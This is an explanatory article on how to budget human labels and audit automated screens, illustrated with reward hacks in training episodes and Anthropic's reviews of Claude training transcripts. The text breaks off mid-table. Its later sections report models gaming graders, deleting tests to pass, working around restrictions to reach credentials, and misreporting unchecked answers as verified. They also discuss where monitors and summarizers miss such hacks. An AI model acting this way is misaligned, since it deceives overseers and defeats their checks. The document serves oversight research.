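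Careful labels can be worth a much higher price once the budget is large enough. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares good labels at $1 each with weak ones at 10 cents each, on five tasks that each have two possible answers. It worked best to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, a mixture between $256 and $1,024, and only good labels above $1,024. Good labels can teach the task only if the budget buys enough of them, and at that point weak labels would only add errors.

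Reviewers can also put more work into each label by picking the best of several answers instead of the better of two. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends this when human labels are scarce, and simpler comparisons when an AI can label cheaply. The paper underestimates the extra work, though. It says that finding the best of N answers takes at most log₂ N comparisons, or three for eight answers, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons for eight answers.

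### Labels for comparing models

Developers also use human labels to compare two models. For models that answer yes-or-no questions, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per case gives the best chance of picking the better model when the budget is large enough. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings at smaller budgets and found no exception.

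Three labels can go to one case or to three different cases. If each label is right with probability q, the measured gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by 2q − 1. At 75% accuracy, a gap of 4 points is measured as 2. Taking the majority of three labels on each case raises the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.69, which makes the measured gap 1.375 times as large. At any accuracy, this increase is at most 1.5 times. Labeling three different cases instead leaves the measured gap at 2 points but divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger improvement. This advantage can disappear if labeling mistakes systematically favor the worse model, or if new cases are expensive.

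*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same using ratings by real people. For a fixed number of ratings, rating every document once produced more stable rankings of competing systems than rating half as many documents twice.

*CharacterFlywheel* appears to contradict this. Its developers concluded that evaluation needs several labels per pair, because single-label tests could hardly distinguish trained reward models from untrained ones. But they compared the two kinds of test on the same collection, not at the same cost. Removing the pairs on which annotators disagreed also made the test easier, which is not the same as making its labels more accurate.

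The answer changes when a developer also wants to measure disagreement among people. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with between one and 500 raters per case, and fitted the simulation to five sets of real ratings. They simulated two models, one that answered as people did and one that mixed in random noise, and looked for the smallest budget needed to tell them apart reliably.

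The researchers tried several measures. Accuracy checks only whether a model's most common answer matches people's most common answer. Total variation compares the full spread of answers. If 70% of people call a comment toxic and the model does so in 50% of its samples, the shares differ by 0.2 for "toxic" and 0.2 for "not toxic", so the total variation, as the study defines it, is 0.4. For a noise level of 30%, the table gives the smallest successful budget and the number of raters per case that worked best at that budget.

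| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater | 1,000 labels, 120 raters |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 labels, 1 rater | 250 labels, 40 raters |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 labels, 100 raters | 250 labels, 240 raters |

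One or two raters were best for accuracy on every dataset except the one with 12 categories, while dozens or hundreds were best for total variation. An earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found in a simulation on seven datasets that as many as 100 responses per case could make comparisons more reproducible.

These rater numbers shouldn't be applied directly to real models. A thousand labels with 120 raters per case cover only eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 raters cover a single tweet. The simulation can work with so few cases because it adds the same amount of noise to the worse model's answers on every case. A real model might be worse only at sarcasm, for example, and eight comments could easily include no sarcastic ones. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or validate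 the results with newly collected ratings.

The simulation also drew each rating separately, but in practice the same person rates many cases, and a harsh rater shifts all of those ratings in the same direction. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracks individual raters across cases and finds that doing so increases both the budget needed and the best number of raters. On one measure, the best number for the chatbot safety data rose from 40 to 100.

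### Where depth is worth the price

Gold labels justify more thorough review because their mistakes aren't averaged out later. For the test set in *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students labeled every comparison. The team discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria, and then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. Dropping conflicts makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the cases where an AI rater is most likely to fail. A developer that wants to know how a rater handles hard cases has to pay for more time or expertise to settle them.

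A developer who wants to know how opinion divides on a contested judgment needs many reviewers. Suppose 60% of people would find an answer acceptable. A panel of ten has a 37% chance of a tie or a majority against it, while a panel of 100 has less than a 3% chance. But more reviewers help only if people have opinions to report. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that combining answers can't recover a preference that nobody holds. Adding reviewers would then only make a meaningless average more precise.

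Rare, severe failures also need several reviews per case, but a majority vote is a poor way to combine them. In the hypothetical screen, 80 of the 278 flagged training episodes contain reward hacks. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 30% of hacks and raises false alarms on 20% of clean episodes.

| Rule | Judgments | Hacks found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 278 | 56 | 40 |
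| Two reviewers, and either can raise an alarm | 556 | 73 | 71 |
| Three reviewers, and the majority decides | 834 | 63 | 21 |

Letting either of two reviewers raise an alarm finds ten more hacks than requiring a majority of three, and takes a third fewer judgments. It also produces 50 more false alarms, which is acceptable if a missed hack does much more harm than a false alarm. Shared blind spots would reduce the benefit here too. If both reviewers tend to stop partway through long transcripts, the developer would do better to pay one of them to read to the end.

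Reviewers can't find a problem in an episode they never open, however thoroughly they read the others. If one episode in a thousand contains a hack, a team that carefully reads 100 random episodes has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Thorough reading therefore works best after an automatic screen has checked every episode.

### A second look at doubtful cases

A developer can review some cases more thoroughly than others by collecting one label for each case and then deciding which cases need more. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes two rules for doing this with images. Under the first, the developer keeps collecting labels for an image until confidence in the combined answer passes a threshold, with a maximum number per image so that a few impossible ones don't use up the budget. This suits collections that are very large or still growing. Under the second, the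 developer gets one label for every image, then repeatedly sends the image with the least certain label to another person until the money runs out.

The split in votes is a poor measure of that uncertainty. Sheng and colleagues first tried relabeling the cases with the most closely split votes, but in the long run this did worse than spreading the labels evenly across all cases. If reviewers are right 60% of the time, a case with 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other looks mixed, although the answer is practically certain. The method kept adding votes to such cases and never returned to cases where the first few votes happened to agree on a wrong answer.

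Their better measure estimates the probability that the current majority is wrong, without assuming anything about how accurate the reviewers are. It is 31% after a two-to-one vote, 6% after three votes to none, and close to zero at 600 to 400. They also used the uncertainty of models trained on the labels so far. Starting with three labels per case, each right 60% of the time, they compared the average accuracy of the resulting models across the 12 datasets:

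| How they assigned further labels | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Evenly | 73.7% |
| By uncertainty in the votes | 76.4% |
| By uncertainty in the models | 78.8% |
| By both | 79.5% |

The simulated labelers were equally accurate on every case and made independent mistakes, as Sheng and colleagues acknowledge. A case was therefore doubtful because some labelers had erred by chance, and more votes would settle it. With real reviewers, a case is often doubtful because it is hard.

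Voting does little for the hardest cases. Going from one reviewer to three raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), by the three-vote formula. The gain is largest, at 9.6 percentage points, when reviewers are right about 79% of the time. It falls to 4.8 points at 60% and to zero at 50%. A second look at a hard case should therefore add something the first reviewer lacked, such as more time, better tools or expert knowledge.

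### Three ways to spend 400 hours

Suppose a developer has 10,000 sentences to check and 400 reviewer hours. The example assumes the following:

- Every sentence is either true or false, all are equally important, and a sentence without a label is worth nothing.
- A normal judgment takes 2.4 minutes. It is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the sentences and 60% of the time on the doubtful quarter, or 75% overall.
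- Reviewers make independent mistakes on sentences of the same kind.
- A hurried judgment takes 1.2 minutes and is right 78% of the time on the clearer sentences. Hurried reviewers can still recognize the doubtful quarter.
- A second look takes 4.8 minutes, replaces the first label, and is right 80% of the time on doubtful sentences.

Each plan below uses all 400 hours.

| Plan | Sentences labeled | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
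| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One normal judgment on every sentence | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 75% |
| Three votes on a third of the sentences | 3,333 | 2,780 | 553 | 83% |
| A hurried pass, then a second look at the doubtful quarter | 10,000 | 7,850 | 2,150 | 79% |

To rank the plans, the developer must decide how many right labels make up for one wrong one. In training, if mistakes are random, one right label roughly cancels one wrong label. On that basis, the second-look plan scores 5,700 (7,850 − 2,150), the single pass 5,000 and the three-vote plan 2,227. The three-vote plan overtakes the single pass when it takes 2.4 right labels to make up for one wrong one, and the second-look plan when it takes about 3.2.

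The harm is probably well above that for gold labels. The developer could go further and keep only the sentences on which all three votes agree. That would leave about 1,530 labels, 95% of them correct, but doubtful sentences would be underrepresented.

Whether the second-look plan beats the single pass depends on how people respond to the pace. If hurried reviewers were right less than about 73% of the time on the clearer sentences, instead of 78%, the single pass would produce more correct labels. The same would be true if reviewers taking a second look were right less than 66% of the time on doubtful sentences. That could easily happen, since reviewers with three minutes per question did much worse in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

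Shared errors would hurt the three-vote plan most. If voting helped only as much as it did in the DeepMind study, 400 hours would cover about 1,800 sentences at 80.6% accuracy. The plan would then be barely more accurate than the second-look plan and cover less than a fifth as many sentences.

A small supply of cases can also remove the need to choose between reviewing many briefly and a few thoroughly. A team with 400 hours of reviewer time and only 500 training environments to approve could spend 48 minutes on each. It would only have to choose between one long inspection and several shorter ones by different people.

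## Measuring what a triage system misses

However thoroughly people read flagged episodes, they can't catch bad ones that the screen passed, and they can't tell how many there are. Suppose a model produces a million training episodes, of which 1,000 are bad, and an automatic screen gives these (invented) results:

| | Bad | Clean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
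| Not flagged | 200 | 997,800 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers who read the 2,000 flagged episodes find that 800 are bad, so they can measure the screen's precision directly, at 40%. The screen also missed 200 bad episodes, which makes its catch rate 80%, but reviewers can't calculate that rate because nobody has read the missed episodes. If the screen had missed 7,200 bad episodes, its catch rate would be 10%, and reviewers would have seen the same 2,000 episodes.

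Labels on the flagged cases alone cannot show how many bad cases a screen missed, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They imagine a second situation in which the flagged cases are identical but every unflagged case is bad. The flagged cases would have the same labels in both situations, so a method that uses only those labels cannot rule out the second. Someone has to read unflagged cases to do that.

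### A random sample of unflagged cases

The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of what the screen passed. If a share p of the unflagged episodes is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all clean is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after reading n episodes and finding no bad ones, a team can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

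If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged episodes and find no bad ones, up to 0.1% of the unflagged episodes, or about 1,000, could still be bad. With 800 bad episodes found among the flagged ones, the catch rate could be as low as 45%.

A sample of 3,000 is also too small to give a good estimate when the screen has really missed 200:

| Bad episodes in the sample | Chance | Estimated number missed | Estimated catch rate |
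| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 333 | 71% |
| 2 or more | 12% | 665 or more | 55% or less |

To show that the screen missed no more than 200 episodes, reviewers would have to read about 15,000 unflagged ones and find none that it should have flagged. At two hours per transcript, that would take 30,000 hours. Some doubt would remain, because if the screen had missed exactly 200, a sample of that size would still contain none of them 5% of the time.

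Tests of finished models can also miss rare harmful behavior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that behaves harmfully once in 1,000 attempts has a 73% chance of producing no harmful output in a 313-prompt test.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that to rule out m missed cases among N unflagged ones, auditors have to read a number of cases roughly proportional to N/m. This holds even if they use each label to choose the next case. Cleverer sampling can't remove this requirement without further assumptions about where the missed cases are.

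### Why a low rate of leftover problems can mislead

Audits often report the share of unflagged cases that turned out to be bad. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the exact relationship between this share and the catch rate:

bad share of unflagged cases = prevalence × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − share flagged)

In the example, the share of passed episodes that contain a problem is 0.001 × 0.2 / 0.998, or 0.02%. A share this low doesn't show that the screen is good, because when problems are rare, nearly everything any screen passes is clean. Flagging 2,000 episodes at random would leave a share of only 0.1%.

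*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) audited a triage system for 124,757 GitHub discussions. A small language model labeled each discussion as toxic or not, and a second model picked out the 1,874 labels most likely to be wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed those in about 16 hours and changed 169 of them, including 155 on toxic discussions that the first model had labeled as not toxic.

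They then read 4,800 of the unflagged discussions that the first model had labeled non-toxic and found four toxic ones. They report a false-negative rate of 0.083% (95% confidence interval 0.023% to 0.213%). This is the share of these discussions that are toxic, whereas a false-negative rate is normally the share of toxic discussions that a system misses. Across all of the roughly 122,000 unflagged discussions labeled non-toxic, it implies about 100 missed toxic ones, with a range from 28 to 260. Triage had led reviewers to 155 of the toxic discussions that the first model missed, so it caught about 60% of the model's misses, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 85%.

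*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses "false-negative rate" in the same way for a screen that looked for posts revealing details about an AI agent's owner. Reviewers found 6 such posts among 361 that the screen had passed, and the paper reports a rate of 1.7%.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most screens give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. If missed problems tend to score just below the threshold, reviewers can find more of them by sampling that region more heavily. To avoid biasing the estimate of how many problems the screen misses, the team weights each sampled case by one divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers read one in 12 cases from a region, each problem they find there counts as 12.

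Suppose 180 of the 200 missed episodes are among the 18,000 with scores closest to the threshold, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 980,000. Reviewers read 1,500 from each group. On average they find 15 bad episodes near the threshold. Each counts as 12, because they read one in 12 of that group, so the estimate for the group is 180. The typical error in the estimated total is about half what it would be with a simple random sample of 3,000.

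Sampling more heavily near the threshold gives weaker protection against misses far from it. Reviewers will probably find no bad episodes in the 1,500 drawn from the larger group, but by the rule of three that group could still contain almost 2,000. If a simple random sample of 3,000 had contained no bad episodes, the upper bound on the total would have been about 1,000. If the greatest danger is a new kind of hack that the screen scores very low, heavier sampling near the threshold takes reviewers away from the episodes where that hack would appear.

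A poor score doesn't bias the estimate, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out, but it makes the estimate noisier. A good score can reduce the noise substantially. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a model that picked out paragraphs about wages and flagged only 7% of the text. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of 600 at random, reduced the spread of the estimated catch rate from 0.034 to 0.014. The same method can also measure precision. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of face recognition, checked extra flagged matches in the two bands nearest the threshold, then weighted the results by band size.

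Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant added to the score gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. Violating items were 6 to 11 times as common in samples that used the risk score as in samples weighted by views alone.

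Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation, selecting items by views multiplied by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself, because a few items with tiny chances of selection received very large weights.

Dobi and colleagues also warn that the audit itself can produce false alarms. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of clean items, about half of the measured violations are false. In the example with 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged episodes, the same error rate would produce about three false alarms, each adding 333 to the estimated number of missed hacks. A team can avoid this with little extra work by having an expert check every problem the audit finds, since there are so few.

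An audit also has to be repeated as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, a screen that caught 80% of an early version's hacks may catch far fewer once the model has learned different ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities.

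### Planting known problems

Planting known cases lets a developer estimate the catch rate without searching for rare problems. If a developer inserts 100 known hacks among the episodes and the screen flags 85, the estimated catch rate for hacks like those is 85%, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. The developer can also measure how often reviewers recognize the planted hacks that reach them.

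The result depends on how well the planted cases represent the real ones. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from published studies, then asked a language model to find them. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It caught none of the entries swapped between columns or between studies, and cited page numbers to support them. A test with only one kind of error would have given a misleading picture of how well the model finds errors.

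Planted reward hacks can give a misleading catch rate if they differ from the real ones. Suppose a screen catches 95% of hacks that edit the tests but only 20% of those that exploit a bug in the grader. If every planted hack edits the tests, the developer measures a catch rate of 95%. If real hacks are split evenly between the two kinds, the true rate is 57.5%. A developer can't plant a kind of hack that nobody has thought of, so only a random sample of cases can reveal one.

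Planting also makes problems more common, which changes how the reviewers being measured behave, as it did in the experiment by Chen and Howe. The increase can be large when reviewers read unflagged episodes. Adding 30 known hacks to a sample of 3,000 raises the share of bad episodes from about 0.02% to 1%. If the developer later stops planting, reviewers may become less alert, and the measured catch rate will no longer apply. Planting continuously keeps working conditions the same as in the test.

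### Comparing two screens

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, estimates how many problems two screens missed from how much their findings overlap. Reviewers read everything that either screen flags and confirm which cases are bad. The team then calculates

estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both

Suppose screen A finds 800 bad episodes, screen B finds 600, and 480 are on both lists. B found 60% of A's 800. If B also finds 60% of the episodes that A missed, its 600 are 60% of all the bad episodes, so the total is 1,000. The screens found 920 between them, leaving about 80 that neither found.

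*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used a version of this formula adjusted for small samples. A keyword search flagged 49 of 2,000 prediction markets and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 on both lists. The estimated total was about 91, compared with the 75 that at least one search had found.

The method assumes that the screens are independent, so it usually undercounts when they tend to miss the same cases. Suppose half of 1,000 hacks are blatant and half are subtle, and each of two screens catches 95% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, each finds 575 hacks and they share about 471, so the formula gives a total of only 702. The team would think that each screen catches 82% of hacks, when it actually catches 57.5%. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of undercount is common in public health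 and demography.

Using two AI screens makes this worse, because AI models often make the same mistakes. Kohli tested a panel of nine AI judges, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their mistakes had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set. Two human reviewers may not be independent either. Chen and Howe cite research in which a second person tended to miss the same targets as the first.

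A second screen is much more useful if it works from a different kind of evidence. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on AI agents' actions. Two activity logs lost records when parts of the logging system shut down, while a separate complete record gave the true number of actions. Because the two logs failed together, the 95% confidence interval based on them alone contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Comparing the logs with the final state of the agents' working environment raised this to 269 runs, or 97%. That figure excludes 23 runs with technical problems, and would fall to 90% if they were all counted as failures.

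The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval was barely wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time. For reward hacks, a developer could compare a monitor that reads the transcript with a check of the files the model changed. Hacks that both the monitor and the file check are likely to miss would still make the estimate too low.

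False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimated total, because they lengthen each screen's list but seldom appear on both. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) reports a simulation of disease records with 500 true cases, in which the standard estimate averaged about 697. Reviewers therefore have to confirm the flagged cases before anyone applies the formula.

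### Separating the screen's misses from the reviewer's

A triage system catches a bad episode only if the screen flags it and a reviewer then recognizes it, so a miss at either stage lets it through. The overall catch rate is therefore

overall catch rate = screen's catch rate × reviewer's catch rate on the bad cases it flags

If a screen catches 90% of 1,000 bad episodes and reviewers recognize 70% of the ones it catches, they find 630, or 63%. The screen misses 100 and the reviewers miss 270. Improving the screen to 95% would raise the overall catch rate to 66.5%, while improving the reviewers to 85% would raise it to 76.5%. A developer who measured only the screen might spend money improving it when improving the reviewers would catch more.

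Reviewers' misses take much less work to measure than the screen's, because bad episodes are common among flagged cases. In the earlier example, the screen flagged 800 bad and 1,200 clean episodes. If reviewers miss 30% of the bad ones and raise false alarms on 20% of the clean ones, they clear 1,200 episodes, of which 240 are bad. An expert who rereads a random sample of 200 cleared episodes will find about 40 bad ones, enough for a useful estimate.

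Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the screen's measured catch rate. If reviewers miss 30% of bad episodes everywhere, they find 560 among the flagged episodes, and a large enough audit of the unflagged ones gives an estimate of 140 that the screen missed. The estimated catch rate is still 80%, because both counts are too low by the same proportion. But reviewers tend to miss more when problems are rare, as they are among unflagged episodes. If they miss half of the bad episodes in the audit and still miss 30% of the flagged ones, the estimate of what the screen missed falls to 100 and its catch rate appears to be 85%.

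*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for human errors when a team knows how often people make them. The correction assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, people and the AI judge make mistakes independently. This assumption is doubtful if both find the same subtle hacks hard to recognize.

### A production system that recorded its audits

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another system at Pinterest, which looks for low-quality content. Simpler models handle the easy items, and a model that reads both images and text scores the harder ones. High-scoring items go to people, while the system passes the others and sends only a sample of them for audit. When this model replaced an earlier one, the share of harder items that passed without review rose from 20% to 42%, and the estimated miss rate fell slightly, to 13.2%.

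The system records each audited item's chance of selection, so the team can estimate

miss rate = weighted bad items among those passed / weighted bad items among all those labeled

Suppose reviewers find 900 bad items among those the system sent them, and two more in an audit of one in every 50 items the system passed. Each of those two represents 50 passed items, so together they count as 100, and the miss rate is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. Without the weights it would look like 2 / 902, or 0.2%. Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can hide some misses.

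They used six months of past data to test ways of retraining the model. Each month they updated it with 50,000 examples, then measured its miss rate on the following month's items, assuming it passed the half with the lowest scores:

| Retraining | Average miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21.69% |
| Representative random examples | 17.73% |
| Guarded selection | 13.29% |

Guarded selection mixed random examples with recent ones and ones with uncertain model predictions. It rejected any batch whose share of bad items or spread of scores differed too much from normal traffic. Random examples alone achieved almost half of the improvement, and the best method still included them.

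Retraining on examples the model had gotten wrong led to far more misses than retraining on random or uncertain ones. In a separate test on the final month, the miss rate was 71.9% with the model's own errors, 15.6% with random examples and 16.0% with uncertain ones. Passing half the items at random would have missed 50%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to a distorted set of labels. These comparisons used past data for a single type of low-quality content, and nobody tested the retrained models on live traffic.

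### How selected cases distort a reward model

A reward model can learn a false pattern from perfectly accurate labels if the selection of cases creates that pattern. Suppose a model writes 5,000 short answers and 5,000 long ones, and 10% of each contain a false claim. A screen sends every short answer to reviewers, but only those long answers that contain a false claim. Reviewers then see these cases:

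| | Reviewed | With a false claim | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Long answers | 500 | 500 | 100% |

A reward model trained on these labels would learn that long answers are always false, although length has no bearing on whether an answer is true. Reinforcement learning would then push the main model toward short answers. Testing the reward model on held-back labels from the same reviewers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those cases went through the same screen.

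Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical version, in which the treatment decision determines whether doctors can observe a patient's recovery. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail here, even when the data include every factor that influenced the selection. In the example, weighting can't restore the accurate long answers, because they had no chance of review.

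A small random sample solves this. If reviewers also read one in 50 of the other 4,500 long answers, they see 90 accurate ones, and each counts as 50 in training. The weighted data then contain 5,000 long answers, 10% of them with false claims, so the false pattern disappears. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes the same remedy for medical alerts. It also explains how selection distorts tests, since a model can look worse than it is when most test cases are hard and better when most are easy.

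Selection can also happen without a screening step. Some developers train reward models on what users do, such as copying an answer, but users react to only some answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a training method that corrects for this selection, and reports better reward models and better results when developers use them to train other models.

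Choosing cases may still make training more efficient. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels, using methods that included choosing pairs of answers with a large predicted difference in quality. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selected and random preference pairs at equal budgets and found random selection hard to beat. A developer that selects most of its cases can set aside part of the budget for random ones.

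A developer can't use the same random cases both to improve a screen and to certify the improved version. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the statistical guarantee holds only if the developer settles on the screen before looking at the audit labels. If reviewers find three missed hacks and the developer adjusts the screen to catch them, the new screen will do well on that sample whether or not it catches other hacks. The developer then needs a fresh sample, which for rare problems means reading thousands more episodes.

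## How AI companies screen training data for human review

Anthropic's system cards, the testing and safety documents it publishes with new models, describe how the company screens training episodes. A model summarizes a sample of the episodes, automated tools flag behavior that deserves attention, and staff read the summaries and some of the original transcripts.

The practice goes back at least to May 2025, when Anthropic included a "reinforcement learning behavior review" in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one example, Claude Opus 4 was asked to prove a theorem, worked out in its private reasoning that the theorem couldn't be true, and still submitted a reasonable-looking solution. A reviewer who saw only the solution would have had to find the flaw in the mathematics.

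Later cards give sample sizes. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Opus 5, which followed in July 2026, it reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from thousands of training environments.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of training | Much of the process | The final phase |
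| Model that wrote the summaries | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| How the tools chose what to raise | They scored every summary for surprising or concerning behavior | They looked for recurring behaviors and for rare but notable ones |
| What people read | Summaries and related transcripts, at many points during training | Summaries and underlying transcripts, plus notable claims from about 400 transcripts that Claude models read in full |
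| Most notable finding | Speculation about how to satisfy graders | Confident answers that the model's reasoning didn't support |

Both reviews used recursive summarization, in which a model generally summarizes each transcript, then summarizes batches of those summaries, and repeats the process until the result is short enough for a person to read. If each batch held 100 items, 1.5 million summaries would shrink to 15,000, then to 150, then to two. A detail appears in the final summary only if every round keeps it, so a behavior that occurred in only a handful of episodes can easily be lost. This is a good reason for the tools to look for rare behaviors separately.

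People could not have read all 1.5 million episodes themselves. It would have taken three million hours at two hours per transcript, the time the *TRAIL* annotators needed. Experts read hundreds of transcripts for the whole alignment assessment of Opus 5, which also covered tens of thousands of test transcripts. Even if they had read 900 and all of them came from training, that would be about one for every 1,700 episodes summarized.

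### What the reviews found

The clearest problem in the Opus 5 review was overconfidence, mostly in mathematics. In one episode, the model guessed the answer to a visual puzzle about a folded cube. Its private reasoning shows that it chose B because B is the usual answer to such puzzles, but it told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent when folded, as if it had checked. In another episode, it repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 and then submitted 0.82 without explanation.

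Opus 5 also did more than users asked, especially in coding. When asked to explain how a feature worked, it noticed a bug in its earlier work, considered asking for permission, and then fixed the bug and added tests. Opus 5 disclosed such additions in every episode that the Claude models read in full, though sometimes only partly. Anthropic also lists more serious behavior, including deleting tests to pass and working around restrictions to reach credentials, but doesn't say how often it occurred.

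The Opus 4.8 review reports that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or worked out the scoring formula from a baseline score and optimized for that. If the sample had 300,000 transcripts, that would be about 300 episodes.

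That figure counts only what the screen could find in the text, so it doesn't measure the true rate. Anthropic also analyzed the model's internal activity, which suggested that similar reasoning was present but unstated in what it calls a small but nonnegligible fraction of episodes. Comparing the two methods is useful because they rely on different kinds of evidence, but people outside the company can't use the comparison to estimate how many episodes both missed without knowing how many each found and how many both found.

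### What an outsider can infer about missed episodes

Anthropic automatically screened 15% of Opus 5's reinforcement learning transcripts. A bad episode therefore had to pass through several stages before anyone recognized it:

chance of discovery = share screened × chance the summary keeps the problem × chance the tools raise it × chance staff recognize it

Only the first of these numbers is public. If the other three were 80%, 80% and 70%, the chance of discovery would be 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 7%.

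A 7% catch rate would be terrible for a system meant to remove every bad episode, but it would matter much less if the goal were to learn what kinds of bad behavior a model has picked up. If a kind of hack occurred 100 times and each instance had an independent 7% chance of being caught, staff would almost certainly find at least one. If it occurred only ten times, they would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one.

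The assumption of independence is the weak point. If the summarizing model misclassifies a certain hack as clever engineering, it will probably describe all 100 instances that way, and staff may never learn about it. A bigger sample wouldn't help. In the Opus 5 review, an older Claude model summarized the work of a newer one, so the two may have shared some blind spots.

Reading 400 transcripts in full avoids losing details to summarizing. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose them, but even if it drew them at random and found no instance of some behavior, by the rule of three that behavior could still occur in up to 0.75% of episodes, or about 11,000 of the 1.5 million. Claude models also did this reading, and a person examined only the claims that seemed noteworthy, so people had little chance to notice anything the models missed.

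Anthropic reports seeing "no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals" in the Opus 5 episodes. This is fairly good evidence against behavior that is common and easy to recognize, but much weaker evidence against behavior that is rare or looks innocent in a summary.

Outsiders could judge the screening better with four more numbers: how many episodes the tools flagged, how many flagged episodes people read, how many were real problems, and how many problems people found in a random sample of the rest. The account of the Opus 5 training review gives none of them. Anthropic has published some test results for its monitoring. In one test, a key component of its training monitor detected roughly 90% of realistic reward hacks often enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on tests of its automated monitoring. But tests on known problems can't replace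 a random sample of the episodes the tools didn't flag.

### 133 million exchanges and 92 transcripts

The August report also disclosed a screening failure on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, so nobody reviewed the flagged conversations. During that period, about 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges.

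Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during those months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The number of red-teaming transcripts in the table comes from subtracting the other two groups. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke dangerous behavior on purpose, as a test.)

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Reported as read by staff |
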